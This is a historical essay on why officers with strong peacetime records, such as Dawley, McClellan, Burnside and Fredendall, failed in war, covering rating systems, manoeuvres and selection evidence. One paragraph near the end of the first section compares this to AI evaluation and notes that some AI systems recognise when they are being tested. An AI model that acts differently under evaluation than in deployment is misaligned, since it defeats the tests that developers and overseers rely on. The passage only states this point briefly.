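# Commanders Promoted in Peacetime Who Failed When War Began

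## What a peacetime record shows and what war demands

Armies pick most of their commanders before anyone has seen them command in battle. They rely on the peacetime record, which is everything an officer's superiors know of him before war, including his postings, written reports, school results, conduct in exercises and reputation. Some officers with excellent records then fail in their first campaign. One was Major General Ernest J. Dawley, who led the American VI Corps in the landings at Salerno, Italy, in September 1943. Shortly after the landings, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, wrote to George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, about his decision to remove Dawley. In the letter, which Carlson quotes in *‘The Marshall System’ in World War II, Myth and Reality* (2020), Eisenhower called Dawley "a splendid character, earnest, faithful and well informed".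 His only objection was that Dawley could not command effectively in battle "when the going is rough" and grew "extremely nervous and indecisive".

Both halves of that judgement can be true, because a superior can see earnestness and knowledge in an office or a classroom but needs a battle to see the rest. Eisenhower was also justifying his own decision in the letter, so it is good evidence of what he thought and weaker evidence of how Dawley behaved. By Eisenhower's account, Dawley did his best at Salerno, but whatever composure he had shown in peacetime did not carry over to battle.

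### Levels of command and relief

A division in the Second World War had about 15,000 soldiers. A corps such as Dawley's contained several divisions, a field army several corps, and an army group several field armies. Below the division came the regiment, the battalion and the company. The commander's work changes from level to level. A company commander can see most of his men, while a corps commander works through a staff and other generals and relies on reports that may be hours old. So when an officer does well with a division and badly with a corps, the reason may be the larger command rather than war. Marshall worried about this two months before Pearl Harbor. Carlson cites a letter in which Marshall recalled the trouble the Army had in France in 1918 with corps commanders who had never led a division in combat.

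Relief is the removal of an officer from command. It is "for cause" when the reason is the officer's performance or conduct, rather than age, illness or a need for him elsewhere. A relieved American general in the Second World War could also lose rank, since many generals held a temporary wartime rank above their permanent one. Eisenhower thought commanders who could not meet the standard should return to their permanent rank.

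Reliefs from command are easy to trace in the files, but counting them captures only the failures that a superior noticed and chose to act on. Superiors also do not apply one standard at every level. Carlson studied six American generals who, in his judgement, did badly at critical moments. Both corps commanders among them lost their posts. Mark Clark and Courtney Hodges, who led field armies, and Omar Bradley, who led an army group, kept theirs. The sixth, Simon Buckner, died of wounds on Okinawa. In his memoirs, Eisenhower gave reasons for hesitating to relieve a commander, including that troops may take the relief as a verdict on themselves and that the replacement may be no better.

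### How officers rise in peacetime

The oldest rule is seniority, which means promoting officers in order of length of service. Rawson explains in *The Divisional Commander in the U.S. Army in World War II* (2011) that the US Army promoted this way between the world wars at every rank below general. The book follows the twenty-five generals who commanded American divisions in Normandy in June and July 1944. One of them, Clarence Huebner, had reached the temporary rank of lieutenant colonel by the end of the First World War but did not hold it permanently until 1938. Seniority at least stops an officer from flattering his way upward, but it gives his superiors no information about his ability.

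Every six months an officer's superior rated him in an efficiency report and gave him a number, and the Army averaged the last ten numbers into a general rating that covered five years. According to Rawson, a rating above 6.5 marked an officer for promotion ahead of his peers, one below 4.5 marked him for discipline or reclassification, and senators closely examined any nominee for general rated below 5.5. The superior also estimated the highest command the officer could hold. In June 1930 Marshall praised Major Omar Bradley's common sense and "absolute dependability" and put his limit at a regiment in peace and a division in war, but fourteen years later Bradley commanded an army group.

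Averaging ten reports reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks, but no peacetime rater had seen how his officer made decisions after losing a third of his infantry in a morning. Friendship could also inflate the ratings. General Lesley McNair, who ran the Army's training headquarters and vetted candidates for division command, distrusted ratings from the National Guard, the part-time state forces, because an officer there might be rating a lifelong friend or business associate. It is also unclear how much weight the reports gave to conduct under stress, since Rawson could not find a form from the 1940s and inferred the rated qualities from a 1991 form.

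Schools gave superiors more time to observe officers. The Command and General Staff School at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, taught officers to run a division, and the Army War College taught them to run a corps. Leavenworth students worked tactical problems on maps while a large staff of instructors watched. In the early 1920s the commandant argued that each efficiency report from the school deserved special weight because it reflected the views of a dozen or more experienced officers. The instructors could tell whether a student reasoned clearly and wrote orders that others could follow, and they took marks off for wrong answers. Attendance does not distinguish good wartime commanders from bad ones, because 135 of the 140 men who commanded American divisions in combat in the Second World War had been through the Leavenworth schools.

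The schools mattered so much because there were few troops to command. Rawson's generals spent about a fifth of the years between the wars commanding soldiers, usually at company level, and about half as students or teachers. A superior deciding whether one of them could handle a division had mostly seen him study, teach and do staff work.

Patronage also influenced appointments. In September 1941 General Jacob Devers needed a chief of staff for the artillery of the Armored Force, and he asked for Edward Brooks, whom he remembered from teaching beside him in 1925 and 1926. Within a year Brooks commanded an armoured division, and he was not one of the five division commanders who lost their posts in Normandy. A patron knows things about a man that a numerical rating leaves out, though he has usually learned them in the same peacetime settings. Carlson thinks patronage did real damage because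 personal connections often outweighed practical considerations such as command experience when the six generals he studied got their posts. But he picked the six because they had failed, and plenty of successful generals had patrons too. Rawson credits ratings and networking together with a 75 per cent success rate among division commanders. Showing that patronage made appointments worse would require comparing well-connected generals with unconnected ones of the same rank.

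### What manoeuvres could test

Manoeuvres, large field exercises in which two sides oppose each other without live fire, come closer to war than anything else on a peacetime record. The War Department's *Umpire Manual* (1944) left each side free to act as it chose, so a commander faced an opponent who could surprise him. The troops really moved, but neutral umpires calculated the effects of fire. When two units met, the umpires put up white flags, halted everyone and counted weapons. A rifle at close range was worth one point, an automatic rifle three and a heavy machine gun ten. The manual's sample company, with its supporting mortars and howitzers, came to 220 points. Attackers needed at least twice the defenders' points to advance, and usually three or four times as many. At three to one, the sample company could push back a defender worth about 70 points but would have to stop in front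 of one worth 150.

The umpires' count assumed, as the War Department openly stated, that every weapon in action fired with full effectiveness for the conditions. A steady company and a terrified one therefore scored the same if they had the same weapons in the same places. The count did not measure how well a commander kept frightened people firing and moving, which is much of a commander's work in battle.

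Loss and fatigue were just as hard to reproduce. The *Umpire Manual* (1941) of General Headquarters, U.S. Army, set the rules for the great American manoeuvres of that year. Under an amendment, an antitank gun overrun by enemy armour was out for the day but could return the next morning, so that its crew did not miss too much training. The manual put the useful length of a manoeuvre at about 48 hours because of fatigue. The 1944 edition allowed larger forces twice that or more. Either way, the exercise ended at about the point where a campaign begins to wear a commander down. Marshall had told Congress in 1940 that leadership in the field depended heavily on "one's legs and stomach and nervous system", which a two-day exercise could test only briefly. The exercises also provided only a limited opponent. He was free to manoeuvre, but he came from the same army and the same schools, and he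 had little time to study his adversary and change his methods.

Commanders could even draw the wrong lesson from an exercise because of its rules. McNair, an advocate of antitank weapons, believed that the 1941 manoeuvres had confirmed the superiority of tank destroyers over tanks. Combat later contradicted him, as Defense Media Network recounts in *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II*. McNair had himself signed the order issuing the umpire manual, which, as amended, set the effective range of a 37-millimetre antitank gun at 1,000 yards against light tanks and 500 against medium ones. An exercise that took these ranges as given could not show that they were wrong.

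Superiors could misjudge how commanders would perform in war. In October 1941 McNair graded the division commanders and wrote of George Patton, "Good; division probably his ceiling". Patton commanded a field army less than two years later. A month before grading Patton, McNair had warmly recommended Lloyd Fredendall, who was then new to corps command and whose readiness to replace weak subordinates he admired. Eisenhower relieved Fredendall after the defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943. These two errors don't establish how often McNair was wrong, and his July 1941 list of promising officers included Eisenhower and Bradley.

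Rawson calls the manoeuvres an excellent way of testing commanders and notes that twenty of the twenty-seven division commanders who took part had lost or changed their posts by the end of 1942. This turnover is consistent with superiors trusting what they saw on manoeuvres, but it cannot show that their judgments were right, because the officers who were removed never led those divisions in battle. Carlson, following the historian Christopher Gabel, doubts that the exercises did much to decide who got the top commands, because Marshall had almost certainly picked his key commanders beforehand.

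### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about failed commanders tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether an officer's peacetime record predicted performance in war. Answering it requires the peacetime records and wartime results of many officers, including some who got a command despite poor records.

Whether the promotion system chose worse officers than it could have is a separate question from how well a peacetime record predicts performance in war, because it depends on how the men who were passed over would have performed. Even if the record predicts badly, the army may have chosen as well as possible if it had no better information. Under strict seniority, an efficiency report could also be an excellent predictor and have no effect on who gets the command.

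The remaining question is whether the commander caused the defeat, since other causes, such as faulty weapons or untrained troops, could have produced the same result. At Kasserine, American soldiers new to battle met experienced Germans, on a line that Eisenhower had chosen over more defensible hills behind it. Fredendall may have been a poor general without being the main reason for the defeat. Eisenhower's letter about Dawley covers only how Dawley performed, not who else could have commanded VI Corps in 1943 or whether he would have done any better.

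It also matters when the officer got his command. Some failed commanders already held high rank when war came, so their cases are evidence about the peacetime promotion system itself. Many of the famous ones rose after war began, on the strength of a peacetime reputation, while a small professional army was becoming a very large one. American planners expected this expansion. The Office of Civilian Defense's *Organization of the Army* (1942) lists supplying the cadres that would train and organise everyone else as one of the Regular Army's wartime tasks. The Army had about 12,500 officers in 1938 and more than 93,000 by 1941, and most of Rawson's Normandy generals were still lieutenant colonels in September 1940. Haste and scarcity affect such appointments in ways they do not affect slow peacetime promotions, but superiors who promote during a war can sometimes wait for battlefield results.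 Eisenhower told his generals in March 1943 that wartime promotion was not a reward for long or faithful peacetime service, presumably because some of them were promoting officers on that basis.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what people believe about such commanders comes from case histories. A good case history, built on letters and orders, can show how an officer came to fail and what his superiors knew when they chose him. But it is not evidence of how common such failures are, and writers usually choose cases in which something went wrong.

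Rawson's count covers a whole group, so it gives a rate. Twenty generals took divisions into combat in Normandy during the seven weeks he covers, and their superiors removed four of them and one replacement. But the rate reflects more than the peacetime record. The divisions bound for Normandy had already changed commanders nearly three times each, on average, since the United States entered the war, so many doubtful choices had dropped out before the landings. The count also leaves out the officers whom McNair rated too low to command a division, some of whom might have done well.

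Statistical studies compare many officers at once and try to allow for differences in their circumstances. This requires surviving records that differ from one officer to another. Leavenworth attendance hardly varies among division commanders, and a 1973 fire at the personnel archive in St Louis destroyed about 17 million files, including those of many generals.

An experiment would settle more than any of these, but it would require an army to assign matched units to commanders at random and send them into equivalent battles, which no army will do. Whether test performance carries over to real use is also a question for AI systems, and there experiments are possible. Developers judge a system by evaluations, which are tests usually run before release, and then rely on it in deployment, where its work has real consequences. Researchers can run the same system many times and change one condition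 at a time. However, some systems show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested, as officers on manoeuvres do.

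## Case histories: Union generals in 1861 and 1862

The American Civil War offers an unusual comparison of commanders because one small peacetime army produced the leading commanders on both sides. Several of the generals the Union first chose for their good reputations had lost their commands or their standing by the end of 1862.

### The army of 1860

In December 1860 the United States Army had 16,367 men on its rolls, according to Newell's *The Regular Army Before the Civil War* (2014). A typical company had thirty or forty men and one or two officers. About nine in ten companies served west of the Mississippi. *Careers of American Civil War Generals in the US Regular Army* (American Civil War High Command) puts 183 of the 198 companies at 79 separate western posts. An officer there might go years without seeing his whole regiment together.

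Officers rose by seniority within their regiments as vacancies opened. On average, it took 44 years to become a colonel of artillery and 37 to become a colonel of infantry. The army had no retirement system, so officers stayed on whatever their health. The nineteen regimental colonels averaged 63 years old, and the oldest was 80. Eleven of them had fought in the War of 1812, according to American Civil War High Command. Thirteen stayed with the Union, and none of them was still on active duty when the war ended.

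In *An Act providing for the better Organization of the Military Establishment* (1861), the U.S. Congress created a retired list on 3 August, thirteen days after the Union's defeat at Bull Run. An officer could retire at his own request after forty consecutive years of service, and a board, two-fifths of it medical officers, could retire a man who had become incapable of his duties. The list could hold no more than seven per cent of all officers. The act provided for removing infirm officers but kept promotion by seniority, so each vacancy went to the next man in rank. A board that the War Department appointed under the act included Joseph Totten, the chief engineer, who had received his first commission in 1805.

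Almost nobody in this army had commanded a large force. Newell describes David Twiggs, one of its senior generals in 1860, leading a division at Cerro Gordo in the Mexican War, so Newell's statement that virtually none of the army's senior leaders had ever fought a major battle goes a little too far. But the whole army that Winfield Scott landed at Vera Cruz in 1847 had about 13,000 men, fewer than a single large corps of 1862. Scott, who was still general in chief when the Civil War began, turned seventy-five in June 1861 and could no longer ride.

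Officers in 1861 also had thinner peacetime records than Marshall's generation did. The army had no professional personnel system, so the government looked at an officer's class rank at West Point, his books, his friends and his brevets. A brevet was an honorary higher rank, usually a reward for gallantry, that let an officer wear the insignia without drawing the pay.

All five Union commanders in this section became generals only after the war began, while the states were raising volunteer regiments, eventually more than 1,700. George McClellan, Henry Halleck and Ambrose Burnside had resigned from the army before the war and gone into business or law. Irvin McDowell and Don Carlos Buell were staff officers who did headquarters work rather than command troops. The five men's failures are therefore evidence about peacetime reputation rather than peacetime promotion, because the officers promoted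 by seniority were the elderly colonels.

### McDowell, Halleck, Buell and Burnside

The table lists each man's first major test as an independent commander, with McClellan's for comparison. The figures are rounded because both armies kept incomplete returns and historians still disagree about Confederate strength.

| Commander | Test | Union force | Confederate force | Union losses | Confederate losses |
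|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | First Bull Run, 21 July 1861 | 35,000 (18,000 in the fighting) | 32,000 (18,000 in the fighting) | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| Halleck | Advance on Corinth, 29 April to 30 May 1862 | over 100,000 | 65,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| McClellan | Seven Days, 25 June to 1 July 1862 | 105,000 | 92,000 to 112,000 | 15,900 | 20,200 |
| Buell | Perryville, 8 October 1862 | 55,000 near the field (22,000 in the fighting) | 16,000 | 4,200 | 3,400 |
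| Burnside | Fredericksburg, 11 to 15 December 1862 | 120,000 | 78,000 | 12,700 | 5,300 |

McDowell had taught tactics at West Point, served on a general's staff in Mexico, won a brevet at Buena Vista and studied military affairs in France. That was a good education by the standards of 1861, but he had never commanded troops in battle. He had the support of Salmon Chase, the Secretary of the Treasury, and in May 1861 he went from major to brigadier general. Two months later he led 35,000 men, mostly new volunteers, against the Confederates at Bull Run in northern Virginia.

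McDowell's plan was reasonable. Part of the army would hold the Confederates' attention while a column marched around their left. The column started late and took hours longer than he expected, and his regiments then went into the fight one or two at a time, so he never attacked with his full force. In the afternoon Confederate reinforcements arrived by rail from the Shenandoah Valley, where another Union force had failed to keep them, and the Union retreat became a rout.

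Organisation and control of the battle failed, and it is hard to tell how much was McDowell's fault and how much was the army's. He had asked for more time to train his men. Lincoln reportedly answered that the Confederates were just as green, which was true, but a long night march followed by an attack is harder for untrained men than holding a hill.

Halleck was known for his intellect, and the army nicknamed him "Old Brains". He had graduated third in his class in 1839, and Newell notes that his *Elements of Military Art and Science* (1846) stimulated the study of military theory in the United States. As head of the department at St Louis from November 1861, he brought order to a chaotic administration and shared the credit when subordinates won battles. He took the field himself only in April 1862, when he set out with over 100,000 men to capture the railway junction at Corinth, Mississippi.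 His army took a month to cover about twenty miles because it dug trenches at almost every halt. The Confederates left by train before he could attack.

Whether Henry Halleck failed at Corinth depends on what he was trying to do. He took the town with few casualties, and Lincoln made him general in chief in July 1862, but his critics think he should have destroyed the army defending it. He was markedly unwilling to attack, although he outnumbered his opponent by about three to two. In Washington he was reluctant to give orders, and tended to advise generals instead.

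Buell was wounded and earned brevets in the Mexican War, then spent thirteen years in the adjutant general's department, which ran the army's paperwork. He was a strict and capable organiser, and McClellan, a friend, sent him to command in Kentucky in November 1861. Lincoln wanted him to march into East Tennessee, where much of the population was loyal to the Union. McClellan repeated the instruction, but Buell had real difficulties with roads and supplies, and he never went. In April 1862 his troops reached Shiloh, Tennessee, in time to help win the second day of the battle.

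Buell commanded the Union army at Perryville in October 1862. For hours one of his three corps fought nearly the whole Confederate force present, while he sat at headquarters a few miles away. He said he did not learn of the battle until late in the afternoon because wind and hills muffled the guns. The Confederates withdrew, and the Union kept Kentucky. Buell pursued slowly and lost his command that month. Perryville is an odd example of defeat because Buell failed to control the battle but achieved his main object.

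Burnside had the least distinguished prewar record of the five. He finished in the middle of his class, reached Mexico after most of the fighting was over, and left the army to manufacture a carbine of his own design, a venture that ruined him financially. He made his reputation during the war, in early 1862, when he landed on the North Carolina coast with about 12,000 men and captured Roanoke Island and New Bern. Lincoln then offered him command of the Army of the Potomac, the main Union army in the East. Burnside refused it twice because he did not think he was competent to lead so large a force.

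Burnside accepted command of the Army of the Potomac in November 1862. He meant to cross the Rappahannock River at Fredericksburg before the Confederates could gather there, but the pontoons for his bridges arrived more than a week late, partly because of confusion in Halleck's headquarters. By then the Confederates held the heights behind the town. Burnside still attacked on 13 December, sending brigade after brigade uphill towards a stone wall that none of them reached. He accepted the blame in writing. Nothing in his peacetime record had shown that he could command so large an army. The government inferred from his earlier success with 12,000 men that he could lead 120,000, though Burnside himself had doubted it.

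### McClellan's record and rise

Before the war, McClellan had the best record of any Union officer his age. He graduated from West Point in 1846, at nineteen, second in a class of fifty-nine, and won two brevets as an engineer in Mexico, where he was often under fire. In 1855 the War Department sent him to Europe with two older officers to study its armies and the Crimean War. He wrote a long report on how those armies were organised, and the Army later adopted his cavalry manual and saddle design. After resigning in 1857, he helped run two railways.

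McClellan's experience understandably impressed people in 1861. The Union had to organise, supply and move enormous numbers of men, and he had studied European armies and managed railways. The governors of Ohio, Pennsylvania and New York all wanted him for their state forces. He also looked like a general. *Abraham Lincoln and George B. McClellan*, published by Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, quotes William Stoddard, one of Lincoln's aides, who remembered a faultless uniform and a man "admirably educated" for his duties. On 14 May 1861, at thirty-four, McClellan became a major general in the regular army, where only Scott ranked above him.

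Before the war, McClellan had never commanded more than a company. In 1853, while surveying railway routes through the Cascade Mountains, he picked a pass without a thorough reconnaissance and missed three better ones nearby. He refused the territorial governor's order to take a party through his chosen pass in winter, relying on false reports of deep snow. The episode looks ominous now because in 1862 he again believed the worst report of an obstacle and did not go to check. But biographers notice such episodes because they know what happened later, and plenty of young officers must have balked at a winter march and gone on to fight well.

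George McClellan had already hesitated in battle, with a few thousand men, before he received the Union's main army. At Rich Mountain in western Virginia, his first battle in command, in July 1861, he sent William Rosecrans around the Confederate position with part of his force and was to support him when the attack began. McClellan heard the firing, could not tell who was winning, and stayed where he was. Rosecrans won without him. The public saw a victory at a time when the Union had few others. The *New York Herald* called McClellan the Napoleon of the present war, and after Bull Run Lincoln summoned him to Washington. Rable, in *Lincoln and McClellan*, quotes the *Chicago Tribune* predicting that McClellan would "commit no mistakes".

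The skills McClellan had shown in peacetime carried over to war. He took over a beaten, disorganized force of about 50,000 in July 1861 and by November had turned it into a drilled army of 168,000. He ringed Washington with 48 forts and strong points and 480 guns. He inspected his regiments constantly and looked after their welfare, and the men adored him. Rable says that even the historians most critical of McClellan praise this work.

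### His estimates of the enemy

McClellan's worst recurring error was greatly overestimating Confederate troop numbers. His estimates for 1862 appear in telegrams and a report published in the *Official Records*, the government's collection of both armies' wartime papers.

| Date | McClellan's figure for the enemy | Later counts of the enemy | McClellan's own force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1861, Washington | 150,000 | 35,000 to 60,000 that autumn | 50,000 in July, 122,000 in September |
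| April 1862, Yorktown | 100,000 or more | about 13,000 on his arrival, with more on the way | 58,000, rising to 102,000 |
| 25 June 1862, Richmond | 200,000 | 92,000 to 112,000 | 105,000 |
| September 1862, Antietam | 97,000 | about 40,000 | 75,000 to 87,000 |

McClellan produced the August 1861 estimates of enemy strength himself. His overestimates are often blamed on Allan Pinkerton, the detective who ran his secret service, and Pinkerton did give him inflated numbers, but not these. McClellan supported them with the story of a Confederate deserter he had questioned, which Lincoln, Secretary of State William Seward and Scott all declined to believe. Because the figures were his own, it is more likely that his caution influenced his beliefs about the enemy, as well as those beliefs making him cautious. Nobody can now determine how much each influenced the other.

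In the spring of 1862 George McClellan shipped his army to the Virginia Peninsula, southeast of Richmond, the Confederate capital. A small Confederate force blocked his way at Yorktown, and he spent a month preparing a siege. The defenders left before his heavy guns could open fire. By the end of May he was close to Richmond. Joseph Johnston, the Confederate commander, was severely wounded on the first day of the battle of Seven Pines, and Robert E. Lee took his place.

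Lee attacked in late June, in the battles called the Seven Days. On the third day, at Gaines's Mill, he sent about 57,000 men against McClellan's 34,000 north of the Chickahominy River. Most of the Union army was south of the river, facing a much thinner line in front of Richmond, but McClellan did not order it to attack. That night he decided to retreat. His rearguards fought well all week. At Malvern Hill on 1 July they repelled Lee's assault, losing about 3,000 men to Lee's 5,650. McClellan spent the opening of that battle aboard a warship on the James River, and afterwards he ordered the army to withdraw again.

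Lee lost more men than McClellan during the Seven Days. McClellan had built an army good enough to hold its ground, but he retreated. His biographer Stephen Sears writes that McClellan's conduct would have been "essentially sound" if he had really faced as many men as he imagined. Sears also estimates that McClellan rarely had less than a two-to-one advantage in 1861 and 1862. That estimate fits the autumn of 1861 and roughly fits Antietam, but not the Seven Days, when the two armies were about the same size and Lee's may have been slightly larger.

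McClellan had his best chance in September 1862, when Lee invaded Maryland. Union soldiers found a copy of Lee's orders, which showed that he had split his army. McClellan moved faster than usual, but not fast enough to defeat the parts before they reunited. On 17 September, at Antietam Creek, he attacked Lee's line in one place after another instead of all at once, and he kept most of two corps out of the fight. The Union lost about 12,400 men and Lee about 10,300, a much larger share of his army. McClellan did not renew the attack the next day, and Lee recrossed the Potomac River. Lincoln removed McClellan from command in November.

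### The case for McClellan

Most well-known historians of the war are critical of McClellan. Rable lists Bruce Catton, T. Harry Williams, Sears and James McPherson among his critics, and Warren Hassler, Joseph Harsh and Ethan Rafuse among his defenders. Williams (1952), in *Lincoln and His Generals*, treats McClellan as one stage in Lincoln's long search for an effective commander, and sees Lincoln's persistent "meddling" in military affairs as crucial to the Northern war effort. McClellan's supporters describe the same meddling as a cause of his defeats. In April 1862 Lincoln kept back a corps of more than 30,000 men to protect Washington, and in August the government withdrew the army from the Peninsula over McClellan's objections.

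The corps that Lincoln withheld from McClellan would have mattered in front of Richmond, where the numbers were close. Its absence does less to explain why McClellan stopped at Yorktown, where he had several times as many men as the defenders. He had also stopped at Rich Mountain, before Lincoln had withheld any troops from him.

Rafuse offers a different defence in *McClellan's War* (2005). He presents McClellan as the champion of moderation, who wanted to restore the Union as it had been, and blames the administration as well as McClellan for the failure of that policy. A general with this aim had reasons to prefer manoeuvre and sieges to bloody battles. Some of what looks like timidity may have been a considered judgement about what kind of victory would bring the South back. That helps to explain how McClellan approached Richmond, but not his belief that 200,000 men were defending it.

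The sources are also a problem. Lincoln's secretaries John Hay and John Nicolay wrote the ten-volume biography that shaped the standard story. During that work, Hay told Nicolay in a letter quoted by Rable that, in writing about McClellan, they must "seem fair to him, while we are destroying him". McClellan had nearly finished his own memoirs in 1881 when a warehouse fire burned the manuscript. After his death, his literary executor published a patchwork in its place, including extracts from McClellan's letters to his wife that his critics have used ever since. Hay's bias is a reason to distrust his account of McClellan's motives, but it has less effect on the troop returns or McClellan's own telegrams.

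McClellan's removal is also poor evidence of military failure, because the reasons for it were mixed. He was a Democrat who opposed emancipation, and people were already talking of him as a presidential candidate. Rable thinks Lincoln's hopes for a second term were one reason McClellan never received another command.

Francis Palfrey, a Union veteran who wrote in 1882, thought McClellan the best commander the Army of the Potomac had had, and stressed that McClellan had faced the Confederates when they were strongest. Few people now agree with that ranking, and Rable doesn't. Grant's defence is harder to dismiss. He spoke of the "vast and cruel responsibility" that fell on a young man with a new army, and believed that McClellan might have done as well as anyone if he had started lower and fought his way up. Rable concludes that there is a good deal of truth in the standard story that McClellan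 was slow and timid and overestimated the enemy.

### Grant and Sherman

Ulysses Grant graduated twenty-first of thirty-nine from West Point. He commanded a company in Mexico and won brevets there, but he left the army in 1854 amid talk of drinking. He failed at farming and at selling real estate, and in 1861 he was a clerk in his family's leather store. When war came, he wrote to the adjutant general offering his services but received no reply. According to his memoirs, he also called on McClellan in Cincinnati on two successive days, hoping for a place on his staff, but was not able to see him.

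The governor of Illinois gave Grant a regiment that nobody else could manage. In February 1862, leading a small army, he captured Fort Donelson in Tennessee and took more than 12,000 prisoners. In April the Confederates surprised him at Shiloh, where he had not ordered his men to dig in. He held on, and with Buell's help he drove them off the next day. The Union suffered about 13,000 casualties and the Confederates 10,700. Newspapers and politicians demanded Grant's removal, and Halleck took charge in person, leaving him with almost nothing to do. Anyone who judged generals by their first great battle might have dismissed Grant that month.

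William Sherman's case differs from Grant's, though the two are often paired. Sherman had graduated sixth in his class and served respectably, but he spent the Mexican War in California and saw no fighting. He resigned in 1853, tried banking and law, and then ran a military academy in Louisiana. His superiors valued him in 1861. He led a brigade at Bull Run, and in October he took command of Union forces in Kentucky.

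Sherman broke down in his first independent command. He told Secretary of War Simon Cameron that an offensive would need 200,000 men, and he feared an attack by Confederates who had fewer troops than he believed. Newspapers called him insane. Buell replaced him in November, after Sherman asked to be relieved. Sherman had made almost exactly the same error as McClellan, overestimating the enemy's numbers so much that action seemed impossible.

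Halleck sent Sherman home to rest, gave him training duties, and then let him have a division under Grant. At Shiloh Sherman ignored signs of the coming attack, but he fought coolly through the first day, even after a bullet hit his hand. By 1864 he was leading about 100,000 men into Georgia. So his first wartime test, more than his peacetime record, had made him look less able than he was. McClellan and most of the other generals who failed early never had the chance to start again with a division.

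Grant's rise doesn't show that a poor peacetime record predicted success in war, either. Newell counts 102 West Point graduates who had left the army and returned to fight for the Union. They included Grant and Sherman, but also McClellan, Halleck and Burnside, and most of the others are obscure.

### The Confederate comparison

About a fifth of the U.S. Army's officers resigned in 1861 to join the Confederacy, and West Point graduates eventually made up 146 of its 425 generals. If peacetime records were a good predictor of wartime performance, they should have predicted how well the Confederate generals performed too.

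Lee's earlier record seems to have predicted his success in the Civil War. He had graduated second in his class at West Point and won three brevets in Mexico. At Cerro Gordo he found the ravine that let Scott's army get round the Mexican defences. He later served as superintendent of West Point and lieutenant colonel of a cavalry regiment. Scott thought him the finest soldier in the army, and in April 1861 an intermediary offered him command of the Union's field army, which he declined. In 1862 he drove McClellan away from Richmond within a month of taking command of the Confederate army there.

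Lee's first campaign of the war went badly. In the autumn of 1861, his complicated plan to trap a Union force at Cheat Mountain, in western Virginia, failed in the rain, and Southern newspapers mocked him. McClellan, who had served under Lee in Mexico, told Lincoln in April 1862 that Lee was brave but would probably prove timid and irresolute under heavy responsibility.

In 1861, Lee's record looked much like that of an older McClellan. Both were engineers who had graduated second in their class and earned their brevets under Scott, and neither had commanded anything close to an army. Lee had served longer and had spent time with a regiment, which gave him some advantage, but it is difficult to find anything in either record from which Lincoln could have predicted which of the two would attack.

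Braxton Bragg was already famous when the Civil War began. He had graduated fifth in his class, and at Buena Vista in 1847 he galloped his battery into a collapsing line and stopped the Mexican advance with canister fired at a few yards' range. According to legend, General Zachary Taylor calmly asked him for "a little more grape", but Newell cites the regimental history, which gives "give them hell" as the more likely wording. In June 1862 Bragg took over the main Confederate army in the West. He invaded Kentucky but retreated after Perryville, and in January 1863 he retreated from Stones River after nearly winning on the first day. He won at Chickamauga that September but did not destroy the beaten army, and he lost his command after a defeat at Chattanooga in November. By then many of his generals had asked for his removal.

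Bragg trained troops well and was brave under fire, as his earlier record had suggested. He also remained quarrelsome, as he was known to be before the war. Grant's memoirs repeat an old army story in which Bragg, acting as both company commander and quartermaster, refused his own request for supplies. It may never have happened, but officers evidently found it believable. The Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, had fought at Buena Vista and gave more weight to what he had seen of Bragg there.

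Comparing the two armies shows a flaw in judging a selection system by its defeats. Newell cites a count in which West Point graduates led both sides in fifty-five of the war's sixty biggest battles. When both commanders come from the same school, a defeat for one is usually a victory for the other, whatever the quality of the school. But a fault that graduates on both sides shared could count against the system.

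McClellan's failure to destroy a beaten enemy can't explain why he in particular lost his command, because few generals on either side ever managed to do it. Critics hold the same failure against Halleck and Buell, and Bragg failed in the same way after Chickamauga. Hsieh (2004), in *The Old Army in War and Peace*, argues that the pre-war army "both imprisoned and empowered" its commanders, who alone knew how to feed, drill and move an army but were hindered in a war of that size by their isolation from American society. HistoryNet's review, *West Pointers in the Civil War*, describes the central question of Hsieh's later book, *West Pointers and the Civil War* (2009), as why the two armies were generally unable to win decisive victories against each other.

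### War, or the size of the command

McClellan, Buell, McDowell and Grant had all served in the Mexican War as junior officers or on a staff, as had the Confederates Bragg and Lee. Their courage was not in doubt, but none of them had commanded an army before the Civil War. The usual reading, that these men looked good in peacetime and war exposed their weaknesses, leaves out this earlier service.

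Burnside best fits the explanation that generals failed because their commands grew too large, since he did well with 12,000 men and very badly with ten times as many. McDowell fits it too, though he had so little experience of command that almost any battle would have been new to him. McClellan fits it poorly. He waited with a few thousand men at Rich Mountain, much as he later did with a hundred thousand, so the larger command may have made his caution more damaging without causing it.

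Grant's argument about McClellan was, in effect, that a general who is promoted gradually learns from small mistakes. Sherman's career and Grant's own support this, but Burnside's does not. Burnside also rose gradually, leading a brigade at Bull Run, then the North Carolina expedition, and then a wing of the army at Antietam. His men took about three hours to force their way across one bridge there, which was a warning about his generalship.

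McClellan recognized the problem in other officers but not in himself. In early 1862 he had twelve divisions and no corps commanders, because he wanted to see how his division commanders performed in combat before he promoted any of them. Lincoln lost patience in March and named the corps commanders himself, including Edwin Sumner, who had been an officer since 1819.

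## Case history: Lloyd Fredendall and Kasserine Pass

McClellan had wanted to see generals fight before giving them corps. George Marshall could rarely do this in 1942, because few American generals had been in battle since 1918. Major General Lloyd Fredendall took over II Corps in July 1941, sixteen months before he first led troops in combat, at Oran in Algeria. He won quickly there, and Eisenhower put him in command of the American front in Tunisia. In February 1943 the Germans drove his corps back and took Kasserine Pass, and Eisenhower relieved him in March.

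Carlson gives the fullest account of Fredendall's rise but makes some slips about the fighting. Carlson calls the American M3 tank the Sherman, a name that belonged to the newer M4. Howe (1957), in *Northwest Africa*, the Army's official history of the campaign, calls the M3 the General Grant. Carlson also describes Kasserine as the first direct clash between the German and American armies, but American tanks and infantry were already fighting Germans in January, as Howe's chapter *Sparring Along the Eastern Dorsal* shows. Some of the American troops at Kasserine, though inexperienced, had fought Germans before.

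### A reputation for training

Fredendall was born in Wyoming in 1883. West Point expelled him for failing mathematics, took him back a year later after his mother lobbied a senator for a second appointment, and then expelled him again. He then attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1906 he placed first among seventy candidates in the Army's officer examination. The expulsions look like a warning only in hindsight, because he had dealt with his weakness in mathematics by 1906 and none of his known mistakes in Tunisia came from it.

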